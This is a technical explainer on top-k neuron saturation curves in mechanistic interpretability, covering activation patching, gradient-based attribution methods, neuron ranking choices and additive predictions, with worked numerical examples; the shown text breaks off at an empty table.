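# Top-k neuron saturation curves: testing whether a few neurons or a whole layer carry a model's behaviour

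## Neurons, layers and activation patching

A top-k neuron saturation curve is a graph of how far a neural network's output changes as a researcher alters more of its internal units, starting with the most influential. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained network does by the computations inside it. The name comes from two 2026 papers on networks that turn recordings of brain activity into speech: *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, by Maghsoudi and Mishra, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, by Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta. Researchers had drawn much the same graph for language models six years earlier.

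The graph gives evidence about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. When a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, the choice might depend on a single neuron, a few dozen neurons, or small contributions from every neuron in a layer.

### Neurons and layers

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights learned in training, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network, each neuron has one value per input.

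A convolutional network slides small filters along an image or a recording, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter therefore produces a strip or map of numbers, called a channel or feature map. Researchers commonly count a channel as one neuron because a single set of weights produces all of it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off single units in MLPs and entire feature maps in convolutional networks, and called both "units". A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Here a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state, followed through time. In the brain-to-speech decoder, which has both kinds of neuron, 64 convolutional channels feed a recurrent network with 256 hidden units in each of two reading directions, giving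 64 neurons at the first site and 512 at the second. In each case, the layer's activity on one input can be written as a table with a row for every time step and a column for every neuron.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. An MLP inside each layer then works on every token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original width, a step called the down-projection. A transformer neuron usually means one entry of the long vector just before the down-projection. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, as having 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers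 wide, and takes the MLP to be four times as wide as the stream. That makes 6,400 neurons per layer and about 307,000 in the model.

Some papers use "neuron" differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses it for one coordinate of a word's representation at a given layer, rather than for an MLP activation, so "4% of neurons" in that paper may not be comparable with the same figure elsewhere. These different objects are all called neurons because a researcher can overwrite one value and leave the others unchanged. A layer can also be divided along directions that don't line up with single coordinates. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats patching neurons as a special case of patching along directions in activation space.

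### Activation patching, step by step

Patching means copying chosen activations from one run of a network into another and recomputing everything that depends on them. Nanda's worked example uses GPT-2 Small and two prompts that differ in one word. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should finish with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the model should finish with "John". The metric is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "Mary" (its raw score before conversion to probabilities) minus its logit for "John". It is positive when the model favours "Mary".

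1. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations. This is the source run. Suppose the logit difference comes out at +3 (the numbers here are invented for the illustration).
2. Run the model on the second prompt. This is the target run, and suppose it gives −3.
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token, overwrite a single neuron's activation with its stored value from the source run.
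4. Let the model compute all later layers from the altered activations, with its weights unchanged, and read the metric again. Say it is now −2.4.

The single-neuron effect is the patched score minus the target run's own score, here −2.4 − (−3) = 0.6. The two runs lie 6 apart, so this one neuron has closed a tenth of the gap. Patching a set of neurons works the same way, except that step 3 overwrites all of them at once. If *S* is the set and *M* the metric, the joint effect is

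E(*S*) = *M*(target run with the neurons in *S* taken from the source run) − *M*(target run).

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts contain two names, a shop and a bag, and both should be completed with a name. A neuron that only registers "a name comes next" has about the same value in both runs, so swapping it has almost no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. Nanda notes that the example therefore traces information about which name is the answer, but not how the model recognises the task. Results from a single pair of prompts are also noisy. "John" is the more common token, and a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is one reason to average over many pairs, including each pair with its roles reversed.

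The effect of patching a whole layer depends on the architecture. If everything the later layers receive passes through the patched layer, patching all its neurons reproduces the source run's output exactly. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information from the target prompt around the MLP layer, so even patching the whole layer may move the metric only part of the way to its source-run value.

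### Sufficiency, necessity and ablation

In the example, the copied activation comes from a run with the desired answer and goes into a run without it. If the answer flips, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the target run, which already includes the grammar, the names and the task. Copying from the bad run into the good one tests necessity. If the behaviour breaks, the network needed the original value. Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than finding that damage to a part does harm, but finds both informative.

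The two tests can disagree. Suppose a network has two neurons, both equal to 1 in the good run and 0 in the bad run. If the output is the larger of the two values, copying one good value into the bad run raises the output from 0 to 1, so either neuron is sufficient. Copying one bad value into the good run changes nothing, because the other neuron is still 1, so neither is necessary. If the output is instead the smaller of the two values, copying one good value into the bad run changes nothing, but copying one bad value into the good run lowers the output to 0. Each neuron is then necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher who runs only one of the tests will miss either that the neurons back each other up in the first network or that they work together in the second.

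Ablation removes a neuron's normal contribution and needs no paired input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which may be far from the neuron's usual value. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part of the activation and removes the part that varies between inputs. Resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on an unrelated input, a value the network does produce but that carries the wrong information. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their image networks, the opposite of what one would expect, and they used zero for all their ablations. Maghsoudi and Mishra use resampling in one experiment, keeping a chosen block of activations and filling the rest of the layer from a randomly drawn example.

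Patching in a value that is ordinary for one neuron can still produce an unnatural combination with the others. Grant and colleagues give an example with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. If the source run is at (*r*, 0) and the target run is at (0, *r*), patching the first neuron produces (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre. They prove that for any shape other than a box aligned with the neuron axes, enough patches of this kind will leave the natural range. This may not invalidate a conclusion, since later layers may ignore the deviation, but it may also trigger computations that never occur in ordinary use.

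### Concentrated and coordinated

An effect is concentrated when a few neurons account for most of it and distributed when it takes many. Neurons are coordinated when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is their interaction. In the toy network that outputs the smaller of its two neurons' values, each neuron alone has an effect of 0 and the pair has an effect of 1, so the whole effect is interaction. An effect can be highly concentrated without any interaction, as when ten neurons in a layer of thousands each add 0.1 to the output, for a total effect of 1.

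Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 models and found effects that were concentrated in a few components, but only some of these effects were also additive. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers then copied internal components from the "man" run into the "nurse" run and recorded the proportional change in the ratio. For attention heads, they used a related set of pronoun sentences. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small matched the effect of patching all 144, and across the GPT-2 models the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%, so the effects were very nearly additive. Patching 4% of neurons also matched the effect of patching them all, but the separate effects of all neurons in GPT-2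 Small summed to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3.

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine "synergistically". Some of that gap may come from the metric, which is a ratio and therefore compounds. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects are 0.6 each and sum to 6, while their joint effect is 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add exactly. Compounding makes little difference in the attention-head experiment, where the changes were much smaller (the total effect in GPT-2 Small was about 0.25). The contrast between heads and neurons is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in mechanism than it appears from the raw figures.

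### The saturation curve and its ancestors

To draw a saturation curve for a layer, a researcher patches each neuron separately, ranks the neurons by their individual effects, and then patches the top one, two, three and so on together. If *S*ₖ is the set of the *k* top-ranked neurons, the curve plots E(*S*ₖ) against *k*. Its first point is the largest single-neuron effect, and its last is the effect of patching the whole layer. The curve saturates where further neurons stop adding to the effect. Early saturation near the whole-layer value indicates that the effect is concentrated in a few neurons. Testing for coordination also requires the sums of the single-neuron effects, because a steep curve can arise with or without interaction.

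Curves of this general form predate the patching of neural networks. Research on brain-machine interfaces, which translate the activity of living nerve cells into text or the movement of a robot arm, uses the neuron-dropping curve. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, describes it as a plot of decoding accuracy against the number of recorded cells. Researchers usually add the cells at random. *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings*, for instance, draws five random subsets at each size, in steps of ten units, and fits a new classifier to each. *A Real-Time Brain-Machine Interface Combining Motor Target and Trajectory Intent* instead ranks the cells by how well each one alone predicts a movement's target, then plots accuracy for the top ones together. This is the top-k procedure without the intervention.

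In 2018, Morcos and colleagues plotted a similar curve for artificial networks. They set growing numbers of units to zero in random order and measured accuracy. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Removing units in random order can show how much the average unit matters, but it cannot pick out a small influential set. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ranks units by their activity and removes them in both descending and ascending order, on the grounds that ablating units one at a time reveals almost nothing about how a group works together. The choice of metric can also hide a small influential set. According to *Revisiting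 the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), single units matter a good deal for particular classes of image, but only slightly more than random directions for overall accuracy.

Saturation curves for language models followed in 2020, though not under that name. In the conference paper *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual effects, patched the top ones together and plotted the result, both for the whole of GPT-2 Small and for two early layers on their own. They added neurons 96 at a time to save computation.

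### Reading from neurons and intervening on them

Most neuron-dropping curves measure how much information *k* neurons contain for an outside decoder, whereas patching measures how the network's own output changes when those neurons change. The two measurements can differ completely. If a neuron holds a perfect copy of the answer but its outgoing weights are all zero, a decoder fitted to it scores 100%, yet patching it has no effect. Vig and colleagues gave this as their reason for intervening, since a classifier trained on internal activations can show that a network contains information but not that the network uses it. The measurements of Morcos and colleagues are consistent with this. In their networks for classifying small photographs, how selectively a unit responded to one class was, if anything, negatively correlated with its importance (−0.428), and in a network for handwritten digits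 the correlation was close to zero (0.095).

The curves also behave differently as *k* grows. An experimenter who refits the decoder at each size can give a useless extra cell a weight of zero, so the curve should not fall except through overfitting. Nobody refits the later layers of a patched network. They receive whatever mixture of source and target activations the patch creates, so the effect may well shrink as more neurons are patched. Experiments on living brains can come close to this situation. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* reports that removing three cells out of ten or fifteen from a decoder while it was in use cut accuracy by more than half.

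How neurons are ranked matters as much as how many are manipulated. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to stop at a reward on a simulated track. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons predictably shifted the stopping place when they chose neurons by their effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups when they chose neurons by how strongly each contributed to the network's main patterns of activity.

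## Measuring and ranking single neurons

A saturation curve is only as good as the ranking behind it. To measure neuron *i* over a whole sequence, a researcher patches its entire column in the layer's table of activations, so that it takes its source-run value at every time step. For one pair of inputs *x*, the single-neuron effect on the metric *M* is

eᵢ(*x*) = *M*(target run with neuron *i* taken from the source run) − *M*(target run).

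This is the joint effect E(*S*) for a set with one member. Averaging over *N* pairs of inputs gives the mean effect

ēᵢ = (eᵢ(*x*₁) + eᵢ(*x*₂) + … + eᵢ(*x*ₙ)) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

Sorting the neurons by this number produces an ordering π, in which π(1) is the neuron with the largest mean effect:

ē(π(1)) ≥ ē(π(2)) ≥ … ≥ ē(π(*D*)), where *D* is the number of neurons in the layer.

The top-k set is then {π(1), …, π(*k*)}.

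In the brain-to-speech experiments, the two runs come from the same sentence produced in two ways, for example spoken aloud (the source) and mouthed silently (the target). The decoder predicts a mel-spectrogram, a table of sound energy in 80 frequency bands over time. The metric is the Pearson correlation (PCC) between the predicted table and the true one, so each neuron's effect is a change in PCC (ΔPCC). Maghsoudi and colleagues found mean effects of about 10⁻⁴, on a scale whose maximum is 1.

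### The cost of exact patching

Every neuron needs its own patched pass on every input. The decoder's recurrent layer has 512 neurons and the dataset has 200 samples per speech condition, so ranking the layer's neurons for one source-target pair takes 512 × 200 = 102,400 patched passes. The three speech conditions form six ordered pairs, and with the 64 convolutional neurons included, the whole study takes 691,200 passes. This is feasible for a small decoder, especially at the recurrent layer, where only a single linear layer has to be recomputed after each patch.

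GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, so patching each neuron separately takes about 307,000 passes for a single pair of prompts, or 61 million for 200 pairs. Measuring each neuron's effect at each token takes even more passes, and the count grows with the length of the prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients and use exact patching only for a short list.

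### Attribution patching

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as that activation moves slightly and every other neuron in the layer keeps its value. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the distance that the patch would move the activation:

êᵢ = (source value − target value) × ∂*M*/∂aᵢ,

with the gradient taken in the target run. If the patch covers several time steps, the estimate is the sum of this product over them.

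One backward pass yields the gradients for all neurons at once, so the whole table of estimates takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The same arithmetic gives a factor of about 7.7 million for the model's neurons and 128 for the 512-unit recurrent layer.

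The formula is exact if the metric is a linear function of the activation, and it becomes less accurate as the patch covers more of the network's state. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect it to work better for small components such as neurons than for whole layers.

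Attribution patching can give poor estimates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In one of these models, π₀.₅, the estimates had no significant correlation with the exact effects (r = 0.089). For one kind of altered instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all, while exact patching gave a negative one. The paper plots these effects layer by layer, so the result may have little bearing on single neurons, but it's a reason to check the estimates again in each new architecture.

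### When the slope misleads

Suppose that a neuron's activation *a* affects the metric only through a sigmoid, *M* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is nearly flat at both ends. Attention weights behave this way when a single key changes. Let *a* be 6 in the target run and −2 in the source run. Patching lowers the metric from 0.998 to 0.119, an exact effect of −0.878. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at 6, which is 0.0025, by the activation change of −8, and estimates an effect of −0.020. This estimate is about 45 times too small, so a neuron that has a large effect on the metric would rank near the bottom.

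If the two runs are swapped, the slope is taken at −2, where it is 0.105, and the estimate is 0.84, close to the exact effect of 0.878. The estimate can also be too large. If the target value is 0 and the source value is 8, the slope is at its maximum, and the estimate of 2.0 is four times the exact effect of 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues describe a different failure, which occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron contributes +5 directly and −4.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by just 4%, the estimated total falls to 0.008, which is 25 times too small.

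In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. In three model families, they found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of that response and the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Using the neuron's own curvature as a correction gave a larger error than no correction.

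Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the distance moved and *H* is the second derivative of the metric with respect to the activation, the corrected estimate is êᵢ + ½*H*δ². Computing it takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. They consider an estimate untrustworthy when the added term approaches the size of the original estimate, and in the sigmoid example it is four times as large.

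The correction alone is not enough in the sigmoid example, where it only moves the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the patch into smaller steps and applies the correction at each. With five steps, it gives an estimate of −0.92. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version cut the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end of the path with the average slope along it:

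êᵢ = (source value − target value) × average of ∂*M*/∂aᵢ at points between the two values.

For a single neuron, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes this the exact effect when the number of points is infinite. In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced points give −0.915, an error of 4%.

Following the path separately for every neuron takes more computation than exact patching. A researcher can instead move all the neurons in a layer along their paths together, which requires only one backward pass per point for the whole layer. But each slope then also reflects changes in the other neurons, so the result is no longer strictly a single-neuron effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients, using ten backward passes, with RelP (relevance patching), which needs one.

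RelP uses the same formula as attribution patching but takes the gradient through a linearised copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the input in question. Only its gradients differ, because certain quantities count as constants in the backward pass:

- In normalisation layers, which divide a vector by its typical size, the divisor is a constant.
- In attention, the weights that decide how much each token contributes are constants, so gradients flow only through the content that the heads move.
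- SiLU, an activation function equal to *x* times the sigmoid of *x*, becomes *x* times a constant, namely the sigmoid's current value.

Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP also halves the gradient. Without halving, each factor in 2 × 3 = 6 would get a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving brings the total back to 6, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

At *x* = 3, SiLU returns 2.86. RelP multiplies 3 by the sigmoid's value, 0.953, and also gets 2.86, the exact effect of moving *x* from 0 to 3. Multiplying by the ordinary gradient, 1.088, gives 3.26. RelP matches the exact effect here only because the comparison value is zero. Between −4 and 3, SiLU rises by 2.93, but RelP's constant factor gives 7 × 0.953 = 6.67. RelP therefore doesn't correct for saturation in general, and the case for it is mainly empirical. *RelP* (2025) tested the method on 100 name-completion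 prompts and eight language models. RelP's scores correlated better with exact patching than attribution patching's did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues also obtained smaller sets of neurons with RelP than with integrated gradients.

### Re-measuring the leading candidates

A gradient ranking can serve as a filter. Kramár and colleagues sort all components by the absolute value of the estimate, then work down the list with exact patching. This removes false positives, since patching exposes inflated estimates. It still misses neurons ranked at the bottom, such as the saturated one in the sigmoid example, because they are never patched.

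AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, is meant to rank such components high enough to be checked. When a component feeds directly into an attention weight, AtP* recomputes that weight exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the steps after it. To handle routes that cancel, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example of +5 and −4.8, blocking the later route exposes the +5. Blocking gradients this way moved the largest missed neurons in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, much closer to their true ranks on a pair of prompts about cities and countries. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching when neuron effects are averaged over many prompts, and AtP* for single prompt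 pairs.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to bound the effects of components the filter missed. The researcher patches many random subsets of the leftover components. For each component, they then compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. If effects add, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect of patching that component alone. If pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by the component's total interaction with the others multiplied by the probability that a component is included in a subset, which Kramár and colleagues set at 1% or 3%. A statistical test on these differences then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the leftover components.

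In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) uses a short list of this kind on small language models. He ranks all neurons by their first-order estimates, then measures the effects of the top 300 exactly by patching. His final group of twelve contains the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate. He includes the second six because neurons that are weak alone may still matter jointly.

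Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for neurons that nobody patched. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a given prompt the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. They use some of the 256 exact measurements allowed per layer on a representative sample, take the median error, and add it to every unmeasured estimate. On the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to verify the largest estimates. Adding the same constant to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their signed order, so the method is more useful for the additive prediction, which needs the sizes of the effects, than for deciding which neuron comes next on the curve.

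Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove these errors either. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts within a task. For attention heads on factual questions, a correction learned from a few measured prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%, so most of that error was systematic.

### Signed, absolute and per-input rankings

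Even exact effects don't determine a unique ranking. The table shows three invented neurons measured on two inputs.

| Neuron | Effect on input 1 | Effect on input 2 | Mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neuron A ranks first by signed mean, neuron C by the absolute value of the mean, and neuron B by the mean of the absolute values. Maghsoudi and colleagues use the signed mean, so their top-k set contains the neurons whose replacement helps most, and neurons whose replacement does harm come last. The choice of ranking hardly matters when nearly all effects have the same sign. In the recurrent layer, for example, 94% of effects are positive when the source is speech spoken aloud and the target is mimed speech. The choice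 matters a good deal when the target is speech spoken aloud, because fewer than half of the neurons then have positive effects. An absolute ranking is better for finding which neurons influence the output in either direction.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of a component's effects, because the effects often change sign between prompts and would cancel in a plain average. To measure this cancellation, they divide the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values, and subtract the result from 1. This cancellation ratio is 0 for neurons A and C and 0.875 for B. A component that responds to only one name in a set of prompts will still have a small average, even if it acts strongly on that name.

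Ranking neurons separately for each input avoids this dilution. Maghsoudi and colleagues record a "winner neuron" for every sample, the one whose patch raises the correlation most, and count how often each neuron wins. In the table, B wins on the first input and A on the second. Many different winners would suggest that different neurons help on different sentences, although measurement noise could produce the same result.

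### Interventions, metrics and token positions

Ablation and patching can rank neurons very differently. To first order, the effect of zeroing a neuron is −(target value) × gradient, while the effect of patching it is (source value − target value) × gradient. A neuron that is strongly active on every input will therefore rank high under zero ablation and low under patching.

Yavuz's experiment on questions about capital cities includes twelve such neurons. Their median activation had a magnitude of 2.53 but typically differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12, so setting a neuron to zero changes its activation about twenty times as much as copying in its value from another question. Zeroing all twelve reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but copying in values from other questions had almost no effect.

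The accuracy of a gradient ranking also depends on the direction of patching. On a set of 120 name-completion pairs, Kramár and colleagues found AtP* noticeably less accurate when they copied activations from the good run into the bad one than the other way round. They have no satisfactory explanation, but the sigmoid example at least shows how the same nonlinearity can make the estimate inaccurate in one direction and barely affect it in the other.

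A given push towards the right answer changes the logit difference by the same amount however confident the model already is, but its effect on probability depends on that confidence. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Averaged over prompts, a probability metric therefore gives more weight to neurons that act where the model is unsure. It can also misrepresent a neuron's role because, as Nanda points out, anything that suppresses a leading answer such as "Rome" raises the probability of every other city, including the right one. The logit difference, however, depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks for comparison, and some prompts have several plausible ones. PCC, the decoder metric, ignores overall scale, so a neuron that only multiplied the whole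 spectrogram by a constant would score zero.

The last choice is where in the sequence to patch. Maghsoudi and colleagues replace a neuron's activity at all time steps, Yavuz replaces it only at the final token of the prompt, and Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two tokens as two separate units. Patching only the final token misses any neuron that acts earlier in the sentence, for instance at the subject's tokens. Patching all positions includes such neurons but combines each neuron's effects across tokens, so a neuron that helps at one token and hurts at another may appear to do nothing. The choice also changes what *k* counts. In the scheme of Arora and colleagues, 200 units could be 200 different neurons at one token each or 20 neurons at ten tokens each.

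## Patching the top k neurons and reading the curve

With the neurons in order, the researcher patches them in groups that grow from the top of the list. Let [*t*, *j*] be the entry for time step *t* and neuron *j* in the layer's table of activations. The joint patch of the top-k set *S*ₖ mixes the tables of the source and target runs:

Ã[*t*, *j*] = source value at [*t*, *j*] if neuron *j* is in *S*ₖ, and target value at [*t*, *j*] otherwise.

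The later layers run on this mixed table, and the resulting change in the metric, E(*S*ₖ), is the height of the curve at *k*. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer, a metric, a direction of patching and *N* pairs of inputs. Run both inputs of each pair, store the layer's activations and record the target run's score.
2. Patch each neuron alone on every pair, average its effects, and sort the neurons from the largest mean effect to the smallest.
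3. For a given *k*, start from the original target table and copy in the source columns of the top *k* neurons.
4. Recompute the later layers, subtract the target run's score, and average the result over the *N* pairs. This is one point of the curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for larger *k*, ending with the whole layer.
6. On the same axes, plot the running sum of the mean effects from step 2. This is the additive prediction.

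Step 6 needs exact single-neuron effects, even if a gradient method supplied the ranking, because errors in estimated effects would look like interactions between neurons. Each set contains the previous one, so the change from *k* to *k* + 1 is the effect of patching the next neuron when the top *k* already have their source values. Comparing that change with the effect of patching the same neuron alone shows where along the curve the effects stop being additive.

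A full curve takes one pass for each size and each pair. For the decoder's 512 recurrent neurons and 200 samples, that is another 102,400 passes, as many as the ranking took. Doubling the size each time (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) cuts the number to 2,000. Coarse steps hide the start of the curve. A curve in steps of 96 neurons, like that of Vig and colleagues, looks the same whether one neuron or ninety produce the first rise. Even when the sizes double, the curve's bend is easier to judge on an ordinary axis, because a straight line bends upwards on a logarithmic one.

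### The two ends of the curve

At *k* = 0 the mixed table is the target table, and the effect is zero. At *k* = *D*, the whole layer, it is the source table. If nothing bypasses the layer, the output is then that of the source run, so

E(*S*_D) = *M*(source run) − *M*(target run).

This identity holds whatever the neurons do and however they interact, so we know the right-hand end of the curve before patching anything. A different result means that the experiment has an error or that the comparison scores come from elsewhere.

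Both sites in the brain-to-speech decoder meet the condition. Maghsoudi and Mishra report that patching a whole layer of activations from speech spoken aloud gave a PCC of 0.954 for both imagined and mimed targets. The identity implies this agreement, since nothing of the target input remains to influence the output. But they also list a PCC of 0.752 for ordinary decoding of speech spoken aloud, which by the identity should be 0.954 too. In the other direction, patching imagined activations into speech spoken aloud gave 0.177, compared with 0.725 for ordinary decoding of imagined speech. The ordinary and patched scores therefore can't come from the same decoder on the same recordings, scored against the same spectrograms. They might be consistent if the ordinary scores came from a separate decoder for each speech condition. To know where a curve should end, a researcher needs the source-run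 score from the decoder that received the patches.

The identity fails in a transformer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream gives every component a bypass. Suppose that the logit difference is −3 in the target run and 3 in the source run, and that patching a whole MLP layer raises it from −3 to −1. The curve then ends at 2, a third of the gap of 6. Suppose also that the logit difference is 0 in the source run when this layer is held at its target values. Changing everything except the layer then raises the logit difference by 3. The two effects add up to 5, and the remaining 1 is an interaction between the layer and its bypass.

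The direction of patching also changes the end point. Copying the layer from the −3 run into the 3 run lowers the score from 3 to 0, so this curve ends at a loss of 3, whereas the original curve ends at a gain of 2. The difference of 1 is again the interaction.

A curve for a transformer layer can thus saturate early at a value that is only a small part of the behaviour. In the example, 80% of the whole-layer effect is only 27% of the gap between the runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide patching effects by the full gap, so that 0 means no change and 1 means complete restoration. Dividing by the whole-layer effect shows only how the effect is spread within the layer. A graph that gives both end values lets the reader convert between the two scales.

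### The additive prediction

Maghsoudi and colleagues describe the usual way to read the curve. They take a rapid rise followed by a plateau as a sign that a compact subset of neurons carries the effect, a gradual rise as a sign that the effect is more distributed, and a fall after a peak as a sign that the extra neurons interfere.

Sorting alone produces some of these shapes. Suppose that the neurons' effects simply add. The height at *k* is then

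P(*k*) = ē(π(1)) + ē(π(2)) + … + ē(π(*k*)),

and each step P(*k* + 1) − P(*k*) is the mean effect of the next neuron on the list. Because the list runs from largest to smallest, no step can exceed the one before it. The additive prediction is therefore always concave, meaning that it rises fastest at the start and then levels off or falls. Its straightest possible form is a straight line, which occurs only when all neurons have equal effects. A layer whose eight effects decrease in even steps from 0.22 to 0.03 reaches half its total at *k* = 3 and 80% at *k* = 5, although no neuron supplies more than 22%. So some flattening is no evidence of a small, special set.

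Concavity also gives a test of whether the neurons' effects add. If a measured curve gets steeper at any point, the effects don't add on those inputs, possibly because some pairs of neurons act only together. The test requires ranking neurons by signed mean effect on the same inputs that the curve uses. On fresh inputs the order may be slightly wrong, and ranking by absolute value makes the test invalid because it puts large negative effects between positive ones.

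In an additive layer, the top-k set is the best set of its size, because no other *k* neurons have a larger total effect. If neurons interact, some other set might do better, so the curve gives only a lower limit on what *k* neurons can achieve.

The vertical distance between the measured curve and the prediction, E(*S*ₖ) − P(*k*), is the interaction within the top-k set. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of any set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A set of twelve neurons has 4,083 such subsets. The curve gives only the sum of these terms, so there could be interactions that cancel out even when the measured curve lies exactly on the prediction.

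Yavuz tested additivity by measuring all 4,096 subsets of his groups of twelve neurons. In the earlier capital-city experiment, where he set neurons to zero, the sum of the neurons' individual effects accounted for 99% of the variation in their joint effects, with a slope of 1.00. He also studied questions that need two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). He copied neuron activations from a run on just the part of the question whose answer is Simba, and measured how far the model's preference moved from Scar towards Simba.

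In three small language models, the sum of single effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation in the joint effect of these patches, with slopes of 0.78 to 0.83. A set whose separate effects sum to 5 therefore typically had a joint effect of about 4. A single neuron matches its own prediction by definition, so the shortfall must come from the larger sets, and the measured curve tends to flatten sooner than the predicted one. On the Lion King question, the effect grew smoothly with the number of patched neurons. The additive prediction is a fair first approximation for these groups, but Yavuz chose neurons that had large effects or large estimated effects on their own, which favours additivity.

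### Three layers of eight neurons

The following three invented layers have no interactions, so the measured curve and the additive prediction are identical. Each has eight neurons and a whole-layer effect of 1.00. The single-neuron effects are:

- Layer A: 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01
- Layer B: 0.125 for every neuron
- Layer C: 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15, −0.25

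Adding the effects in order gives the curves:

| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
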